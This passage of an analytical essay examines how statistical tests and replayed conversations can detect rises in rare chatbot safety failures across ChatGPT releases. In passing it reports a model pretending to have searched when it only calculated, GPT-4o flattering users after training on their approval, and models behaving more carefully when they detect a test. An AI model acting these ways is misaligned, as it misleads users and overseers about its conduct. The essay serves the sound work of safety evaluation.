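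Forecasts of the rates themselves were less accurate. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies might have been forecast at 15 or 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

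The simulation's average score was also slightly worse than that of a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like the previous model, although the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. An earlier version of this comparison favoured the simulation, until the researchers found that they had miscopied one of the previous model's rates. The simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to predict large changes, but nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will change.

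Replay also gives the model less reason to suspect a test than artificial tests do. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% in each group of traditional tests. A model that behaves more carefully when it detects a test could look safer on invented crises than it would with real people.

Outside researchers can try the method on public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. For three GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues report an average error factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. About two thirds of the WildChat sample had only one or two user messages, so it contains few of the long conversations in which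 safeguards can weaken.

### What 700,000 replayed replies can reveal

Even a very large replay will miss behaviours that are rare enough. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and calculated how common a kind had to be for the search to detect it reliably. The same calculation applies to replayed conversations. They assumed that the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing one or more kinds above that rate, and they divided this among up to ten new kinds, allowing a 0.5% chance of missing each.

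The number of times a behaviour appears follows a Poisson distribution, so the task is to find the mean λ for which

P(fewer than 10) = Σ e^(−λ) λ^*k*/*k*! = 0.005, summing from *k* = 0 to 9.

A behaviour has to appear 20 times on average (λ = 20) before ten appearances become nearly certain, which is a rate of 20/700,000, or 0.00286%. If one occurrence were enough for the audit to notice a behaviour, a rate of 3/700,000, or 0.0004%, would give a 95% chance of finding any particular kind. OpenAI likewise says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, or 0.0005%.

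The limit of 0.00286% can't be compared directly with the invented service's baseline of 0.03%, because the limit is a share of replies and the baseline is a share of users per week. In the earlier example, 0.03% of users met a failure, and failed replies made up 0.006% of all replies, only about twice the limit. If each of those users had met just one failed reply, the share would have been 0.0015%, which is below the limit.

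Finding that a behaviour exists is also easier than measuring a change in it. If the old model fails in 0.006% of conversations, replaying 700,000 conversations with each model would produce about 42 failures with the old model and 63 with a new model that fails 50% more often. Treating the two sets as independent, a test for this increase would have 66% power. Reaching 80% would take about 1.03 million conversations per model.

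### Giving both models the same conversation

Replay can give both models identical messages, an advantage that the calculation for independent samples does not use. A paired test compares the two models' results one conversation at a time. Only conversations in which exactly one model fails count towards the difference, because those that both models handle well or both fail do not show which model is worse.

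Suppose the old model fails in 60 of a million conversations and the new one in 90, and that both fail in the same 45. The new model fails alone in 45 and the old one in 15. The difference is still 30, but its standard deviation is √(45 + 15), or about 7.7, instead of √(60 + 90), or about 12.2. The variance is 2.5 times smaller, so the developer could detect a 50% rise with about 412,000 conversations instead of 1.03 million.

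If the correlation between the two models' results is ρ, pairing reduces the number of conversations needed by a factor of about 1/(1 − ρ). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Kotawala also warns that multiplying the sample size from some common calculators by 1 − ρ gives only half the number required. In one example, this gave 515 questions instead of the required 1,028.

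How much pairing helps depends on whether the same conversations cause both models to fail. If each model has a small, independent chance of failing in each conversation, the two will rarely fail in the same one, and pairing will hardly help. Generating several replies from each model per conversation would show which conversations are risky for both.

Pairing works well with a sample of crisis conversations. Suppose the old model fails 20% of them and the new one fails 30%, with both failing in 15%. A paired test needs about 117 conversations, while an unpaired test needs 229 for each model. Since these are past conversations, finding them exposes nobody to the new model. A service with 10 million weekly users has about 15,000 users in crisis every week, so it can soon collect enough conversations that chance error is no longer the main difficulty.

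### Errors that more conversations cannot remove

Replaying more conversations reduces chance error, but it does not make the simulation more realistic. Suppose a developer compares the new model's simulated failure rate with the old model's real one. The standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio is then approximately

√(1/*x*₀ + 1/*x*₁ + τ²),

where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the two numbers of failures and τ is the typical size of the simulation's own error on the logarithmic scale. The first two terms shrink as the sample grows, but τ² stays the same.

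OpenAI's median error factor of 1.5 gives a rough value for τ. If the errors follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, centred on zero, τ is ln(1.5)/0.6745, or about 0.60. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, even an unlimited number of conversations could reliably detect only a rate ratio of

e^(2.487 × 0.60) ≈ 4.5.

With a million conversations per model, the smallest detectable ratio is about 4.7, and replaying a hundred million would barely lower it. The calculation is only illustrative. Some of the measured error was chance variation, which makes τ too large, but the 21-fold miss shows that extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

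The developer can do better by replaying the old model through the same pipeline and comparing the two simulated rates. An error that multiplies both rates by the same factor cancels, as it does when a grader treats both arms alike. This probably helps explain why OpenAI's method predicted directions better than exact rates. The comparison is still biased by errors that affect only the new model. If an unrealistic web search makes the new model fail 20% less often in the simulation than in real use, replaying more conversations will make the estimated ratio more precise but won't correct it.

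To find where their errors came from, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with users. Any difference from its real behaviour had to come mainly from the simulation rather than from a change in what users wrote. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If it had been perfectly realistic, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers have since fixed a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users, so later forecasts may be more accurate.

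A perfect environment would still leave out the user's reaction, because the new model writes only one reply, usually after several by the old model. Suppose the new model tends to encourage a delusion slightly more with each answer, until after 40 messages the user stops sleeping and cuts off his family. In the replay, the old model's earlier answers have kept the conversation calm, so the new model's single reply may look harmless. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments that simulated several turns, but those experiments were not specifically about crises, and a simulated user may not respond to encouragement as a person losing touch with reality would.

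## What ChatGPT's releases show about detecting changes

OpenAI has described what it found, or failed to find, in live tests of several ChatGPT releases, but it seldom included the numbers required for a power calculation. The rates that Williams and colleagues measured in real traffic supply some of the missing numbers.

### GPT-4o: a large enough test of the wrong thing

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that led the model to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. An A/B test on a small number of users had looked good. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage patterns. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

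Testing the model on more users would not have helped, because the people who tried it seemed to like it and a larger test would only have made that result more certain. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward signals, so the A/B test partly measured the approval that OpenAI had just trained the model to get.

With the right metric, a small test would probably have been enough, because the change affected many ordinary conversations. Suppose that excessive flattery rose from 5% to 10% of replies (invented figures). Detecting this with the usual error rates takes

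6.18 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 340

independent replies from each model.

Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' ratings and launched it. Two days after the rollout finished, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. General feedback is much less likely to reveal a 50% rise in crisis failures, since fewer than 10 in every 10,000 users would encounter one in a given week. OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy can raise mental health concerns, but it did not report whether the update had made crisis failures more common.

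### GPT-5.1: one confident result out of six

By November 2025, OpenAI was measuring undesired replies about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm directly in its A/B tests. Undesired replies about emotional reliance encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, and do not count as crisis failures here. OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with the October version of GPT-5 Instant, and GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking. The offline results in the table come from OpenAI's fixed set of hard conversations.

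| Harm | GPT-5.1 version | Offline result | Live result | Stated confidence in live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Instant | Slightly worse | Slightly better | Low |
| Mental health | Thinking | Better | Slightly better | Low |
| Emotional reliance | Instant | Slightly worse | Worse | Low |
| Emotional reliance | Thinking | Slightly worse | Better | High |
| Self-harm and suicide | Instant | No regression reported | Neutral | Low |
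| Self-harm and suicide | Thinking | No regression reported | Better | Low |

GPT-5.1 Thinking did get worse on a separate test of self-harm prompts that included images.

Emotional reliance was the only harm with a confident live result, possibly because it is the most common of the three. In later traffic from GPT-5.2 Thinking, Williams and colleagues found 12.6 such replies per 100,000, compared with 5.0 for self-harm and 3.5 for mental health. A test of a given size would collect about 2.5 times as many events for emotional reliance as for self-harm, and 3.6 times as many as for mental health. The improvement in emotional reliance may also have been larger. The offline result for emotional reliance had gone in the opposite direction.

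GPT-5.1 Instant did worse on emotional reliance both offline and live, and OpenAI shipped it while continuing to investigate. OpenAI noted that the model still did better in live use than the August version of GPT-5 Instant. That was an easy standard to meet, because the August version had scored 50.7% on OpenAI's offline test of emotional reliance, compared with 97.6% for the October version.

A regression with "low statistical confidence" is hard to interpret without an interval. Suppose the invented service ran its test with 42,000 users per arm, which gives 30% power to detect a 50% rise. The test would show a non-significant rise about 57% of the time if the new model were 50% worse, and about 45% of the time if the models were identical. These probabilities are so close that the result hardly helps to distinguish the two cases.

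### GPT-5.3 Instant and "no increase" without a sample size

The offline and live results seemed to conflict again in March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on both offline self-harm tests. The share of acceptable replies fell from 92.3% to 89.5% in hard fixed conversations and from 92.0% to 91.1% in simulated ones, so failures rose by 36% and 11%. But in online experiments, OpenAI "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses for self-harm". It gave no number of users, failure rate or confidence interval, and said it would investigate the disparity.

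The apparent disparity may not be real. If the 36% rise also occurred among the invented service's users, a test with 42,000 per arm would miss it about four times out of five. Reaching 80% power would take about 370,000 per arm, even with a perfect grader.

The meaning of "did not observe an increase" also matters. It could mean that the test arm's failure rate was no higher than the control arm's. With 42,000 users per arm, this would happen about half the time if the models were identical, but only 13% of the time if the new one were 50% worse. It could also mean only that the rate was not significantly higher. An unchanged model would meet this looser standard 95% of the time, and a model that was 50% worse would meet it 70% of the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the new model was 50% worse should lower that to about 6% under the first meaning, but only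 to about 16% under the second.

With a million users per arm, the test would almost never miss a 50% rise, so even a claim in the looser sense would be strong evidence against one. Readers can't tell from the system card which situation applies.

The two kinds of test could also disagree because they measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that the company runs its hard conversations on the model alone, without ChatGPT's other safeguards. If those safeguards intercept some dangerous conversations, a worse model won't necessarily produce more failures among users.

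### Comparing each model only with the last

The statement about online experiments reappeared for GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. This time, OpenAI said it had observed no increase for self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, again without giving a sample size or interval alongside the claim. It also scored the earlier models again on self-harm. Subtracting the scores from 100% gives these failure rates:

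| Test and date of system card | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard conversations, March | 7.7% | 10.5% | |
| Hard conversations, May | 6.4% | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| Simulated conversations, March | 8.0% | 8.9% | |
| Simulated conversations, May | 2.4% | 7.6% | 8.7% |

In simulated conversations, GPT-5.3 Instant failed 11% more often than its predecessor in March but more than three times as often in May. OpenAI warns that scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and that the evaluations vary somewhat.

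OpenAI compared models on the hard conversations with an exact McNemar test, a form of paired test, and found no significant difference between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant on self-harm. But GPT-5.3 Instant was already worse than GPT-5.2 Instant. GPT-5.5 Instant failed almost twice as often as GPT-5.2 Instant in hard conversations and 3.6 times as often in simulated ones. A developer could prevent such losses from accumulating by also testing each release against the best earlier model.

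Failures on emotional reliance in simulated conversations rose from 0.5% with GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.7% with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI called this rise statistically insignificant. If the replies were independent, a little over 200 per model would normally be enough to make such a difference significant. The test therefore probably contained very little independent information, perhaps because many replies came from the same simulated conversations.

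### When the grader changes between releases

OpenAI's other models from 2026 show how much an estimate can depend on the measurement method. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, shows the score on hateful content falling from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 86.8% for GPT-5.5, so failures had apparently more than doubled. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations. In July, after OpenAI revised its evaluations, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a merged test of hate and harassment.

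The estimates for ordinary traffic also shifted. In April, OpenAI forecast from simulated replies that GPT-5.5 would break the harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 replies. The forecast for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 8.6 per 100,000 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). But a new simulation of GPT-5.5 found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the fall must have come from changes in the measurement. OpenAI had warned in October 2025 that even small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers when the relevant conversations are so rare.

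These changes also prevented OpenAI from fairly checking its April forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real traffic. OpenAI improved one part of the method by simulating both models through the same pipeline and comparing the results. In this comparison, disallowed replies about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. OpenAI called the change significant under a two-sided Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions without a normal approximation. It used a false-alarm rate of 10% and did not correct for multiple tests.

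That is a lenient standard. Besides the fall in mental health failures, the only significant change was a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content. Williams and colleagues' study has 11 disallowed-content and sensitive-conversation categories. If OpenAI tested that many independent categories, two or more would appear significant up to 30% of the time even if the models were identical. The fall in mental health failures could be real, but the test alone doesn't establish it.

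The same system card gives a useful formula for judging the simulation. If the grader flags *k*₁ replies in real traffic and *k*₂ in an equally large simulation of the same model, chance alone should keep the ratio of the two rates within a factor of

e^(1.645 × √(1/*k*₁ + 1/*k*₂))

about 90% of the time. With 20 flags in each, that factor is about 1.7. OpenAI's median error for disallowed content was a factor of 1.2, and it judged most of the errors to be consistent with chance.

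OpenAI publishes confidence intervals for some safety tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, gives 95% intervals for how often the model resists a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Similar intervals would make OpenAI's statements about live tests much easier to judge.

### Four versions in real traffic

Williams and colleagues provide enough data to calculate approximate intervals for the self-harm rates of four versions of the Thinking model. They list about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 for each earlier version, with one graded reply per conversation. But they also report an extremism rate of 0.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5, which would be a fifth of a reply in 200,000. Some rates must therefore come from larger samples, so the table gives 95% Poisson intervals for both sample sizes (arithmetic).

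| Thinking model | Dates of traffic | Self-harm flags per 100,000 replies | Interval with 200,000 replies | Interval with 700,000 replies | Failures on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 7 – Nov 11, 2025 | 5.6 | 2.7–9.8 | 4.0–7.6 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 12 – Dec 9, 2025 | 5.5 | 2.7–9.8 | 3.9–7.5 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 – Jan 31, 2026 | 5.0 | 2.4–9.2 | 3.5–7.0 | 4.7% |
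| GPT-5.4 | Mar 12 – 26, 2026 | 3.7 | | 2.4–5.4 | 1.3% |

The apparent steady fall in the rate could be due to chance. If all four models had the same true rate, differences at least this large would occur 57% of the time with the smaller samples and 36% with the larger ones. Failures on hard prompts changed much more, falling by almost three quarters between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

With 700,000 replies from each version and a harm rate of 5 per 100,000, the smallest detectable rise is about 69%. That increases to about 98% if the older version has only 200,000 replies, and to about 146% if both versions do. Detecting a 50% rise would take 1.24 million replies from each version. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, so it could probably have collected that many, and the limit was more likely the number of replies it chose to grade.

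The rates also suggest that the invented service's baseline is plausible. With GPT-5.4, self-harm and mental health flags together made up 8.9 of every 100,000 replies, assuming no reply had both. If users received 20 replies a week and each affected user saw four failures on average, as in the earlier example, about 0.045% of users would be affected each week, compared with 0.03% for the invented service. This check is rough because it ignores the grader's errors and nobody has published the number of failures per affected user.

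### A forecast fall and a measured rise

Two other harms became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although the simulation had forecast lower rates for both. The intervals below are calculated from 700,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and either 200,000 or 700,000 for GPT-5.2.

| Harm | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 actual | Rate ratio | 95% interval, smaller sample | 95% interval, larger sample |
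|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.49 | 0.66–3.3 | 0.89–2.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 2.55 | 1.7–3.8 | 2.0–3.3 |

The mental health category covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Its estimated rise of 49% is almost exactly the size that the invented service is meant to detect. But even with the larger sample, the interval runs from a slight fall to a rise of almost 150%, so there may have been no change.

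Chance can't explain the rise in emotional reliance, even after a correction for testing 20 categories. The actual rate was three times the forecast. A perfectly realistic simulation would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so part of the error must have come from the simulation itself. OpenAI's simulated conversations also wrongly showed a fall, with failure rates on emotional reliance in the July system card of 4.7% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

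### Variation from week to week

Emotional reliance did rise in the traffic, but the new model may not have caused it. The GPT-5.2 data cover December and January, including the holidays, and the GPT-5.4 data cover two weeks in March. In between, people who were already attached to another chatbot might have started using ChatGPT's Thinking model. OpenAI also updates system prompts and makes other adjustments while a model is in use.

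Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within each deployment to see how much rates change without a new model. They excluded weeks with unusually little data and all of GPT-5.4, whose sample covered too little of its deployment. For the median category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between adjacent ones. The reverse was true for the categories with the largest variation, so a new model can still bring changes larger than the usual fluctuations.

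Part of the weekly variation is chance. If the GPT-5.2 sample contained 200,000 replies spread evenly over more than seven weeks, each week had about 27,000. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, the grader would flag an average of one to two self-harm replies a week. Some weeks would have none and others three or more, even if nothing had changed. For the rarest harms, readers therefore can't use the weekly figures to tell chance from real changes in use.

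Real fluctuations put a limit on before-and-after comparisons that extra grading can't remove. Suppose a harm's average rate during each deployment typically differs from its long-run level by about 20%, for reasons unrelated to the model. A comparison of two deployments includes this variation twice, so even with unlimited replies, the smallest ratio it could reliably detect would be

e^(2.487 × √2 × 0.20) ≈ 2.0.

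The rise in emotional reliance is larger than that, but it would not be significant if the background rate typically varied by a factor of about 1.5. The published summary does not rule out that much variation for this category.

OpenAI's A/B tests avoid this problem by running both models at the same time, but the GPT-5.1 tests were too small to give precise results. OpenAI's samples of production traffic can be much larger but lack a concurrent control arm. OpenAI could get both a large sample and a concurrent control by randomly keeping a small share of users on the old model for several weeks after a release and grading more than a million replies from each arm. If 1% of 900 million users stayed on the old model and each received 20 replies a week, that would be 180 million replies a week, far more than the 1.24 million needed to detect a 50% rise in the self-harm rate. The test would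 need somewhat more if some users received several of the graded replies.

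## Deciding whether to ship when a rise cannot be ruled out

Suppose a service with 10 million weekly users gives a new model to 1% of them for one week, and the model raises the rate of crisis failures by 20%. About 36 people in the test arm experience a crisis failure, compared with the 30 expected on the old model. The test detects a rise of this size only about 26% of the time. When it misses the rise, the developer sees no significant increase and releases the model to everyone, and about 600 more users a week experience a crisis failure. If the next release comes eight weeks later, the total is about 4,800 additional people.

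The test in this example works as designed. The harm comes from the developer's rule, which allows shipping when the result is inconclusive.

### Two burdens of proof

Under an ordinary test, the developer ships unless the data show a rise. Under a non-inferiority test, the developer chooses a margin, the largest rise it will accept, and ships only if the confidence interval for the rise lies entirely below that margin. Drug regulators use such tests for safety as well as effectiveness. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes the safety version as showing that a treatment does not increase the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptably large amount.

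Let the margin be a share *m* of the baseline rate, and suppose the two models are in fact identical. For a 5% chance of passing a model exactly at the margin and an 80% chance of passing an unchanged one, each of two equal arms needs

*n* = 6.18 × 2 / (*p*₀*m*²)

users. For a margin of 10%, that is 4.1 million. (This treats the margin as a fixed 0.003 percentage points. If it is 10% of whatever rate the control arm shows, the test needs about 4.5 million.) Detecting a 10% rise takes 4.3 million, so the two tests need about the same amount of data. They differ in what happens when the developer has less.

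The table shows how often each rule would lead to shipping a model after one week at each rollout fraction, calculated with a margin of 10% of the control arm's rate.

| Rollout fraction | Unchanged model, ordinary test | Unchanged model, non-inferiority test | 20% rise, ordinary test | 20% rise, non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 11% | 74% | 1% |
| 5% | 95% | 30% | 27% | under 1% |
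| 25% | 95% | 73% | under 1% | under 1% |

At the 1% stage, most models pass the ordinary test and most fail the non-inferiority test, so the decision to ship depends far more on the choice of rule than on the data. At the 25% stage, the two rules usually agree.

The argument for the ordinary test is that delaying a better model also does harm. The old model fails 3,000 people a week. If the new one fails 20% less often, each week of delay allows 600 failures that it would have prevented, as many as a 20% rise would add. At the 1% stage, even this better model would pass the non-inferiority test only about half the time. Li and colleagues note that the opportunity cost of slow releases adds up quickly for companies that release thousands of features a year.

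The ordinary test gives a developer an incentive to collect too little data. With 1,000 users in the test arm, almost any release would pass. Under a non-inferiority rule, a developer who wants to ship has a reason to run a larger test.

The non-inferiority rule has a different weakness, which is that a worse model is more likely to pass if anything makes the two arms look more alike. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial with little ability to detect differences is more likely to find non-inferiority falsely, but not more likely to find superiority falsely. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants cross over to the other arm, the chance of wrongly claiming non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

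Chatbot users who switch back to the old model have the same effect, and so do false flags. With the grader described earlier, which wrongly flags one user in a thousand, a 40% rise in real failures looks like an 8% rise in flags. With a 10% margin, a large enough test on raw flags would almost certainly pass that model. A developer who uses a non-inferiority rule should therefore count only failures that clinicians have confirmed.

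Spotify runs two tests on its "guardrail" metrics, according to Schultzberg and colleagues. One tests whether a change worsens the metric by less than a set margin, and the other tests whether it worsens the metric at all. The second test matters when the sample is large, because a 5% rise can then be statistically significant and still fall within a 10% margin. In that case, passing the first test should not by itself decide whether to ship.

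### Margins that tighten as the rollout grows

A developer can use a wide margin early, when data are scarce, and a narrower one later. The US drug regulator, the FDA, once did this for heart risks from new diabetes drugs. In *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), it asked companies to rule out an 80% increase in cardiovascular risk before approval. If their data could not yet rule out a 30% increase, they generally had to do so in a further trial after approval. The FDA added that an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper confidence limit was below 1.8.

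For the service with 10 million users, the developer could require each stage to rule out a rise of a given size in the harm rate: 80% at the 1% stage, 30% at the 5% stage and 10% at the 25% stage. A model with an unchanged harm rate would pass these stages 98%, 95% and 73% of the time (arithmetic). A model with a 50% higher rate would pass the first stage about 30% of the time and almost never pass the second. A model with a 20% higher rate would pass the second stage about a quarter of the time and almost never pass the third.

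A draft from the FDA (2020) replaced the 2008 guidance. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the draft no longer recommends that every company rule out one specific degree of risk. An FDA official said that companies following the old advice had shown no excess risk of heart disease caused by restricted blood flow. The FDA relaxed its advice after trials designed to rule out a stated rise in risk, so a series of chatbot releases with inconclusive tests would not justify the same step.

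### How undetected rises accumulate

A 5% rise lies within a 10% margin and would pass the ordinary three-stage schedule slightly more than half the time. If ten releases in a row each add 5%, the failure rate rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63). On this service, the number of affected users would grow from 3,000 to about 4,900 a week, although no single release would add more than about 230.

If each release is as likely to lower the harm rate by 5% as to raise it, most of the changes cancel, and the typical net change after ten releases is only about 16% in either direction. The rate climbs steadily only if something keeps pushing it up, which training that rewards agreeable answers because users like them could do.

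Each new treatment in a series may pass its non-inferiority trial despite being slightly worse than the last, a problem medical researchers call "biocreep." *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises this concern about coronary stents and artificial heart valves. These are probably the closest parallel to chatbot versions because researchers may test each generation only against the previous one. Many of the trials the paper reviewed allowed relative margins above 1.5. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, suggests that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials, and a chatbot developer with a release date would be tempted to do the same.

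How often biocreep happens is less clear. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of 11 trials. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and each of the next ten tested whether a new drug kept at least half of the current standard drug's effect. When each drug's effect stayed the same from one trial to the next, at most 6% of the series included the approval of an ineffective drug. In the plotted runs, the standard drug's effectiveness tended to rise and fall rather than decline steadily.

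The results were worse when conditions changed. In one version, the share of patients who could benefit from the drugs fell from 95% to 45% over the series, and in the worst setting 16% of series approved an ineffective drug. Collecting five times as many events lowered this only to about 10%. If the analysts also ignored the uncertainty about the standard drug's effect, the figure reached 48%.

A chatbot developer faces a similar difficulty if it estimates the total change by multiplying the rate ratios from ten rollouts. Each ratio depends on the users, safeguards and kinds of conversation at the time of its rollout. Two models that failed equally often in January might fail at different rates in September if more users are teenagers by then.

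### Comparing every release with a fixed reference

The most direct way to stop small rises from adding up across releases is to compare each release with one fixed earlier model as well as with its predecessor. A 10% margin then limits the total rise instead of allowing another 10% each time. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends basing margins at least partly on the reference drug's original trials against placebo. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the same problem by evaluating all candidate treatment durations in one trial. A fixed comparison is usually feasible for chatbots because developers can run an old model again, whereas drug researchers often can't give patients a placebo again.

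One way to detect a rise that accumulates over several releases is to keep a random set of users on the reference model throughout, as a long-term control group. If 1% of the service's users are in this group, a week is more than enough to detect the accumulated 63% rise. Detecting a 20% rise takes about 521,000 user-weeks in the control group, or a little over five weeks with 100,000 people if each week brings independent information.

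Repeat failures lengthen the test. If a user who encounters a failure in one week has a 10% chance of encountering one in another given week, the test takes about ten weeks. If the chance is 30%, the same 100,000 people can't provide enough information, however long the test runs. A group of 200,000 would then need about eight weeks (arithmetic).

A pooled trend test averages the estimated changes from successive releases and checks whether the average is above zero, without needing a long-term group. If each release raises the failure rate by 5%, a one-week test at 25% rollout detects the rise about a third of the time. Pooling five such tests gives just over 80% power, and pooling ten gives 98%, but the failure rate has already climbed 28% by the fifth release.

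Pooling estimates from shipped releases also tends to understate the rise, because releases whose estimates looked bad by chance will have triggered alarms and not shipped. If every release raises the harm rate by 5%, the estimates for the shipped ones average only about 2.7%, and the power over ten of them falls to roughly 73%. The developer can avoid this bias by pooling only data collected after each decision to ship, which requires keeping some users on the previous model for a few more weeks.

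A simpler rule is an absolute ceiling, where the developer ships only if the data rule out a failure rate above, say, 0.05%. An unchanged model would pass about 93% of the time at the 1% stage, and the ceiling would stay the same across releases. But the rule would allow the rate to drift up by two thirds from its present 0.03%, and it requires an accurate absolute rate, which is hard to measure with an imperfect grader.

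### What a long-term control group costs

Keeping an old model running uses hardware and engineering time, and the old model may not work with new features. The users who stay on it may also experience more failures. If newer models fail 20% less often, the 100,000 people in the control group would have 30 failures a week on the old model instead of 24, or about 310 extra failures a year.

The comparison mostly benefits people outside the control group. The control group's six extra failures a week might help the developer discover a 20% rise that adds nearly 600 a week among everyone else, but nobody in the control group agreed to that exchange. The European Medicines Agency has considered a similar problem in drug trials, and says that giving patients a placebo is often difficult to justify when an effective treatment exists. A placebo might be acceptable if the illness is transient or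 slowly progressive and a limited period without treatment does not cause lasting harm, but a suicidal crisis does not meet those conditions.

A control group is therefore easiest to defend while the developer does not know which model is safer, and it should end once the evidence favours the new one. Until then, both groups should have the same helplines, filters and urgent safety fixes, even though each fix slightly changes the baseline. Rotating people through the control group would spread the burden, but it would also mean switching them between models and losing information about long exposure.

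For comparisons over a year or more, replaying recent conversations through the reference model is probably better than keeping real users on it. Replay exposes nobody to that model's responses, but it can miss harm that builds up over many turns. Keeping a real control group for a few weeks after each release would catch some of the harm that replay misses.

### Weighing the expected losses

Neither burden of proof accounts for what the developer knew before the rollout or how bad each mistake would be. An expected-loss calculation accounts for both. For simplicity, suppose the new model is either 20% worse or unchanged, and that the developer's prior probability that it is worse is 20%.

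In the 1% stage, 35 users meet a failure, against 30 expected. That is below the 40 that would trigger an alarm. From the Poisson formula, a count of 35 is

(36/30)³⁵ × e^(−6) ≈ 1.46

times as probable if the model is worse. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 1.46 gives 0.37, or a probability of 27%.

Shipping a worse model for eight weeks would add 4,800 failures, but delaying it would deprive users of its improvements in other areas. Suppose the developer judges that a week of those improvements for everyone is worth as much as preventing 100 crisis failures. Writing down such a number is uncomfortable, but any decision to ship a possibly worse model implies one.

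Shipping now then has an expected benefit of 800 − 0.27 × 4,800, or about −490, which means about 490 more failures than keeping the old model for the eight weeks. A third option is to give the new model to 25% of users for a week, then ship it to everyone only if an ordinary test detects no rise. The table shows the calculated expected benefit of each option for different priors.

| Prior chance of a 20% rise | Chance after 35 failures | Ship now | Test at 25% for a week |
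|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | +730 | +680 |
| 5% | 7% | +460 | +630 |
| 20% | 27% | −490 | +470 |
| 50% | 59% | −2,050 | +200 |
| 80% | 85% | −3,300 | −15 |

The further test is the best choice across most of the range of prior probabilities of a rise. Shipping at once is better only if a rise was very unlikely to begin with, and holding is slightly better if a rise was already very likely. If the failures that the new model adds are five times as serious as the average, for example because they give information about methods of suicide, the further test becomes the better choice even at a prior of 1%.

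If the developer can't test further, it has to choose between shipping and holding. Under Kaur's general rule, it should ship when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/*L*, where *L* is the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Here *L* is (600 − 100)/100 = 5, so the developer should ship if the probability of a rise is at most one in six.

With a prior of 20%, it would ship after 31 or fewer failures in the test arm. The limit falls to 24 with a prior of 50% and rises to 40 with a prior of 5%. At 40 failures, the ordinary test would already have raised an alarm.

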